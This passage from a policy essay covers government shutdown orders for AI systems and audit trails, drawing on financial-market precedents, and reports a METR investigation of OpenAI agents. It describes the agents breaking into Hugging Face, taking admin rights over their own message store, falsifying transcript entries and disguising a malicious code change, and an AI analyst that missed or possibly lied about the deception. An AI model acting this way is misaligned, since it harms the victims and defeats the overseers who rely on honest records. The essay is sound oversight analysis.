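An official order is therefore poorly suited to an incident that a cooperative company can end on its own. It would be more useful when a company refuses to stop, denies that anything is wrong or wants to restart too soon. Robodebt continued for 34 months after the problem became public because the people in charge did not want to stop it. An outside authority that took two days to decide, which is slow by a trading firm's standards, would still have saved many people from false debts.

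For faster incidents, the government would have to make its decision in advance. The SEC did this for brokers with the Market Access Rule, which requires their systems to block certain orders without waiting for the SEC to examine them. A similar rule for AI could require a training run to stop automatically if the model reaches an unauthorised outside service. Officials would then review the incident while the model was idle. The rule could also require the company to prove every few months that the automatic stop works.

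### California's order and the other bills

Two days before the September incident, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an executive order to speed up independent oversight of AI and advance the creation of a kill switch. Feldgoise and colleagues mention the order alongside Lieu's bill, Senate bill S. 5417 and legislation announced by Thomas Kean Jr., a Republican representative from New Jersey. All the proposals concern controls that could quickly interrupt an AI system or restrict its actions. Some, including Lieu's bill, would also let officials order the use of these controls.

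California's order differs from the bills mainly in its legal force. It took effect without a vote, but a governor's executive order chiefly directs the state's own agencies and cannot by itself create fines like those in Lieu's bill. The order was also only a step towards creating a switch, so it gave California officials nothing they could have used on September 20. Congress could create a nationwide duty, with penalties and a route to the federal courts, but needs much longer.

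The congressional measures were still proposals when Feldgoise and colleagues wrote on November 12. Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, though its sponsors can reintroduce it. A new version would normally also need the president's signature. Donald Trump told reporters in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", as Condon reported. He was speaking about AI development in general, and an emergency shutdown power is narrower than a slowdown, so the remark does not rule out his support. But it suggests that the sponsors will have to persuade him that the two are different.

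### Misuse of the power

A government that can switch off an AI company's main product can also threaten to do so. It might use the power to punish a company that criticises it or to help a competitor. Lieu's bill offers some protection, because the order must be proportionate, Congress gets a report and a court can review the decision. But the Secretary only has to consult the other two officials, who cannot veto the order, and the first appeal goes to the Secretary who issued it. A company earning $27 million a day could lose about $137 million in revenue while it waited five days for a reply, and might give in to an improper demand to avoid that loss.

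Congress could reduce this danger by making every order expire after, say, 72 hours unless a judge extended it. Officials could still act quickly, but they would soon have to show their evidence to a judge. The judge would need access to technical experts and might defer to claims about national security.

The opposite danger, which gets less attention, is that officials who want their country's companies to beat foreign competitors may not use the power when they should. This is another reason companies should have their own duty to stop a dangerous system, even without a government order.

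### Services that depend on the model

Shutting down a widely used model could cause an outage like CrowdStrike's, with hospitals, banks and government offices all losing a service at once. Lieu's bill would require the Secretary to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing the rule on shutdown abilities. It would also require companies to warn users where practicable, though a warning during an emergency may leave users no time to prepare.

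Suspending accounts instead of the whole model would avoid most of the disruption when the source is known. Suppose a model has a million business customers and harmful agents are running in 200 accounts. Suspending those accounts affects one customer in 5,000. If the company's records are only good enough to narrow the source to a group of 50,000 accounts, suspending the group affects one in 20.

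Customers could also protect themselves. A hospital that uses a model to summarise records should be able to return to its older procedure and practise doing so, as Cloudflare's staff practised using emergency access. A service that cannot run for a few hours without one company's model is already vulnerable to an ordinary fault, even if no kill switch exists.

### Models that anyone can download

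A developer cannot recall a model after publishing its weights, just as operators cannot recall a Harpy that is already in the air. People can copy the files, run them on their own machines and remove any shutdown feature. Lieu's bill applies to hosted services and similar arrangements, so it may not cover a company that only publishes weights. The Secretary would, however, have to consider how companies release weights when updating the bill's definitions.

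If a developer could not shut down a dangerous agent, other companies could still limit the harm. Running a very large model for many users takes expensive equipment, so a cloud company might cut the agent off. A network operator might block its traffic. These measures would work best against a large operation in a few known places, and poorly against thousands of small copies in different countries. The last reliable chance to prevent harm from a downloadable model is before its release.

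### Waiting until the harm has happened

Under Lieu's bill, the Secretary could issue an order only after determining that an incident "has occurred". An order that depended on economic damage could come far too late, and waiting for ten deaths would be even worse. At Knight Capital's average rate of loss, losses would reach $100 million in just under ten minutes, before anyone had added up the figures.

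The bill's other categories partly address this objection, because a system that resists shutdown or hides its actions qualifies before anyone has been hurt. But the category of pursuing an unintended goal could cover many ordinary software failures, including a coding agent that deletes a database, so an official looking for a pretext would probably find one. A definition broad enough to let the government act before damage occurs would also give it power over nearly every large AI company.

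A better arrangement would match the length and scope of the order to the strength of the evidence. A credible risk could justify stopping one system for a day, while a longer or wider shutdown would require proof that an incident had taken place. Lieu's bill already uses credible risk for the graduated measures companies might have to prepare, so extending it to short emergency orders would be a modest change. If the alarm proved false, the government could compensate the company for the lost day of business, but it could not undo an attack that succeeded while officials waited for proof.

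## Audit: reconstructing what a fast system did

Whether or not anyone stops a system in time, an audit has to establish afterwards what the system did. It can show what went wrong, who is owed money and what to change, though it usually begins after the harm is over and can't stop anything by itself. Robodebt's refunds, for example, depended on records of who had paid and how much. Auditors need an audit trail, a time-stamped record from which outsiders can reconstruct the system's actions.

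Deciding which actions to reverse can be much quicker than explaining why they happened. On the evening of May 6, 2010, the exchanges needed little more than the price and time of each trade to decide which ones to cancel. The regulators' staffs took until September 30, or 147 days, to explain that day's crash, and their advisory committee published its recommendations the following February, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

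### One record of every order

American regulators used to request trading records from brokers on blue paper forms. An electronic version, still called "blue sheets", replaced the paper in the late 1980s, and stock and options markets later built separate audit trails. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes how investigators combining these records had to convert them to a common format and match orders that might share no identifier, which was slow and caused mistakes.

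In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges and FINRA to build a single record, the Consolidated Audit Trail. Brokers and exchanges report when an order is placed, sent to another firm, changed, cancelled or filled. Software links these reports through their identifiers, so an investigator can follow one customer's order through several brokers and exchanges. Blue sheets cover only completed trades, so they are of little use against spoofing, which relies on cancelled orders.

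The US Consolidated Audit Trail covers shares and listed options but not futures. The 2010 flash crash began in E-Mini futures, so anyone investigating a similar crash would still have to combine two sets of records.

### Why clocks must agree

Identifiers give the sequence of events within one order. They do not show whether one firm's sale prompted another's, and for that investigators have to compare times from different clocks. Suppose firm A sells shares and firm B's program reacts 20 milliseconds later:

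| Event | True time | Clock error | Recorded time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A sells | 10:00:00.000 | 40 milliseconds fast | 10:00:00.040 |
| Firm B reacts | 10:00:00.020 | 10 milliseconds slow | 10:00:00.010 |

In the record, B sells 30 milliseconds before A. An investigator could conclude that B started the fall and A followed.

A rule that the SEC proposed in November 2026 would require firms to keep most clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal time standards, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Two firms could comply even if one's clock was 50 milliseconds fast and the other's was 50 milliseconds slow, so the audit trail could not reliably order events at different firms that were less than 100 milliseconds apart. Clocks used only for orders handled by hand could be off by a second. Firms would have to check their clocks before the market opens and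 again during the day, and keep the results for at least three years.

This precision is enough to reconstruct the main stages of the 2010 crash, which each lasted seconds or minutes, but it is far too coarse for London's microsecond trading races. Aquilina and colleagues could study those races because all the messages came from one exchange.

### Twelve years to build

The SEC approved the exchanges' plan for the audit trail in 2016, and the exchanges reported that it was fully working in July 2024, 12 years after the original order. The plan had allowed for 58 billion records a day, or about 14.6 trillion a year, but 154 trillion arrived in 2024. Some of the growth came from options, for which the typical number of price quotes rose from 8.8 billion a day in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025.

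The SEC had expected the audit trail to cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The exchanges initially budgeted $248 million for 2025 and, after some savings, about $156 million for 2026. The 2026 budget is nearly three times the SEC's estimate, though at 2024 volumes it comes to only about $1 per million records.

In March 2026 the SEC approved further cost cuts, including storing records for less time and doing less processing, according to XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail* (2026). Deleting records sooner is risky because some investigations start late. The CFTC did not accuse Sarao of spoofing until five years after the crash.

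### Privacy, lawsuits and a new owner

A record of every order also reveals what every investor is doing. The original plan would have included investors' names, dates of birth and social security numbers, which worried their brokers as well as privacy campaigners. *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, from the brokers' trade group SIFMA, criticizes the audit trail's privacy risks and cost overruns. PLANSPONSOR's *Trade Groups Push for Overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail* reports that another trade group, the American Securities Association, asked for investors' personal information to be protected.

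The SEC stopped requiring social security numbers and dates of birth in the audit trail in 2020, and American individuals' names and addresses in 2025. In January 2026 it made these changes permanent and allowed the exchanges to delete the personal details they already held. Each customer still has a code in the trail, so regulators can follow that customer's trading across brokers, but regulators have to ask a broker for the name. This is a sensible compromise because investigators can work out what happened before they know who did it, though having to ask for names may delay compensation.

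A lawsuit in Texas also disputes the SEC's authority to require the trail at all, and in February 2026 the judge agreed to keep the case on hold until July. In 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the arrangement for sharing the trail's cost. The SEC approved a revised arrangement on March 16 in its *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026), and the American Securities Association challenged that too.

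In November the SEC proposed taking over the Consolidated Audit Trail. A new rule would replace the 2012 one, brokers and exchanges would report much the same data directly to the SEC, and Congress would provide the money (Umesh, 2026, *SEC moves to reshape Consolidated Audit Trail funding and oversight*). Comments are due by January 25, 2027, and the existing system continues in the meantime.

Better Markets, an advocacy group, wants the SEC to secure funding for the trade-tracking system before taking control of it, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog urges SEC to secure funding before taking control of trade-tracking system* (2026). That seems wise, because Congress could cut the SEC's budget in any year.

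### METR's six days at OpenAI

AI companies have no equivalent of the trail. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then gave access to three outside researchers, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They describe their terms of access in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

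The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate, covering which models took part, what the agents did and why. OpenAI chose the period, June 26 to July 13, which left out the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The agreement also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs. None of the questions concerned whom OpenAI should compensate or what it should change, so the investigation covered only the first of an audit's tasks.

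METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general terms of the investigation. METR could say whether anything important was missing, and it said nothing was, except where noted in the report. METR admitted that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of the wording and redactions, but it stands by its conclusions.

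The researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI at the end of July. The company gave them about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and the reasoning it wrote as it worked. OpenAI had picked these by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the selection could easily miss agents whose part in it was less obvious. The researchers returned on August 5 to ask how OpenAI had assembled the data and to run more experiments. After they noted in their second report that the data were still incomplete, OpenAI invited them back on August 15 and supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by whether an agent had used the agents' main communication channel. Some transcripts were in both sets, so the researchers now had about 1,300 in total, along with more than 70,000 messages and files from the channel.

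To check the larger collection of transcripts, METR drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. It concluded that agents in the collection had produced well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. Because some transcripts had gaps, METR could see only a little over 90 percent of the activity. Both return visits led METR to expand and revise its report significantly, so an audit that ended after two days would have been much less reliable.

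Here too, the transcripts lacked time stamps for individual actions. They showed only roughly when each agent started and finished, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the missing times with the time and computing power available. The researchers estimated them and checked their method against exact times for 20 actions.

They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth but could not search the company's systems themselves. They also could not test the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They could not rule out that other models had played a small part.

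### Event logs under the EU AI Act

Better logs would have made that work easier. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify dangerous situations and major changes to the system, and monitor how it operates. The Act leaves the details open for most systems, but for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, the log must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who checked the result.

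Related articles require developers and the organisations using these systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months. That may be too short, since Robodebt had been running for about 18 months before its errors became widely known. Article 12 also sets no standard for clock accuracy, which will make it harder to compare logs when systems from different companies interact.

The duty to keep logs takes effect with the Act's postponed rules on human oversight, in December 2027 at the earliest. The duty would not have helped METR, because the Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, and an unreleased research model accounted for about 95 percent of the agents in the attack.

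### Six companies and their auditors

On December 3, 2026, six American companies that had signed a safety accord with President Trump in September agreed to let outsiders check their models more regularly. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. By December 31, each must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). The accord is nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026), and a company that misses the deadline faces no penalty.

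Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. The auditors may therefore start before they have a common standard to audit against. A company that hires its own auditor can also replace one that asks awkward questions, a problem familiar from financial auditing.

METR's experience suggests that the contracts should let auditors choose their own samples from the original records and return for more data without an invitation. Auditors should also be able to publish their conclusions even if the company objects, with redactions limited to genuine secrets. Lieu's bill would give CISA stronger inspection powers, but only to check whether a company had obeyed a shutdown order.

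### When the audited party holds the records

An audit based on incomplete records can prolong the harm, as happened when Australian ministers used the Ombudsman's misinformed report to defend Robodebt.

The best protection is a second record that someone else keeps. In the Consolidated Audit Trail, the firm that sends an order and the firm that receives it both report the transfer, so if one leaves it out, the two records will not match. METR had such a check for at least one fact. Hugging Face reported that it cut off the agents' access on July 13, and OpenAI's transcripts matched that report. Auditors of AI companies could ask cloud providers, customers and victims for their records.

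An AI agent under investigation may also tamper with the evidence. METR estimates that over 7 percent of the transcripts contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified. All the cases it found were small experiments and easy to spot, but a more skilful falsification might leave no trace. By July 19 the agents had also gained administrator rights over the system that held their messages, and OpenAI did not copy those messages until the following day. METR considers it unlikely that agents had altered them significantly but could not rule it out. A company can reduce this risk by immediately copying every log entry to a separate machine that its agents have no permission to change.

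### More records than people can read

Many of METR's transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. If the 1,300 transcripts averaged 3 million tokens, they contained about 2.9 billion words in total. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need almost a century of working days to finish them. At the highest rate OpenAI allowed, its models could process the same text in about ten minutes.

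The researchers left most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol and checked what they could. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. One initially missed a large amount of data for a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The same model had also powered about 5 percent of the agents in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had lied about those agents. Still, the researchers could not have completed the investigation in six days without AI.

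The Consolidated Audit Trail is far larger than a collection of agent transcripts, but it is easier to check because its records have fixed fields. A program can count every cancelled order, and another investigator can repeat the count. Interpreting an agent's transcript takes judgment, so an auditor could use models from several companies and test each with planted violations, just as an agency can test its benefit reviewers with planted errors.

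### Explanations written by the system

As the Replit case showed, an agent's report on its own actions is poor evidence unless other records support it. The reasoning in METR's transcripts is more useful than an explanation requested afterwards, because the agents wrote it while deciding what to do. But what agents write as they work can also be misleading.

In one case, an agent proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and attached a description that made it look harmless. The AI analyst that reviewed the transcript did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst suggested that the first might have been too harsh, partly because other agents had approved the change. METR's researchers disagreed with both. An auditor who read only the agent's description and the analysts' summaries could have missed the deception. Comparing the description with the code would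 expose it.
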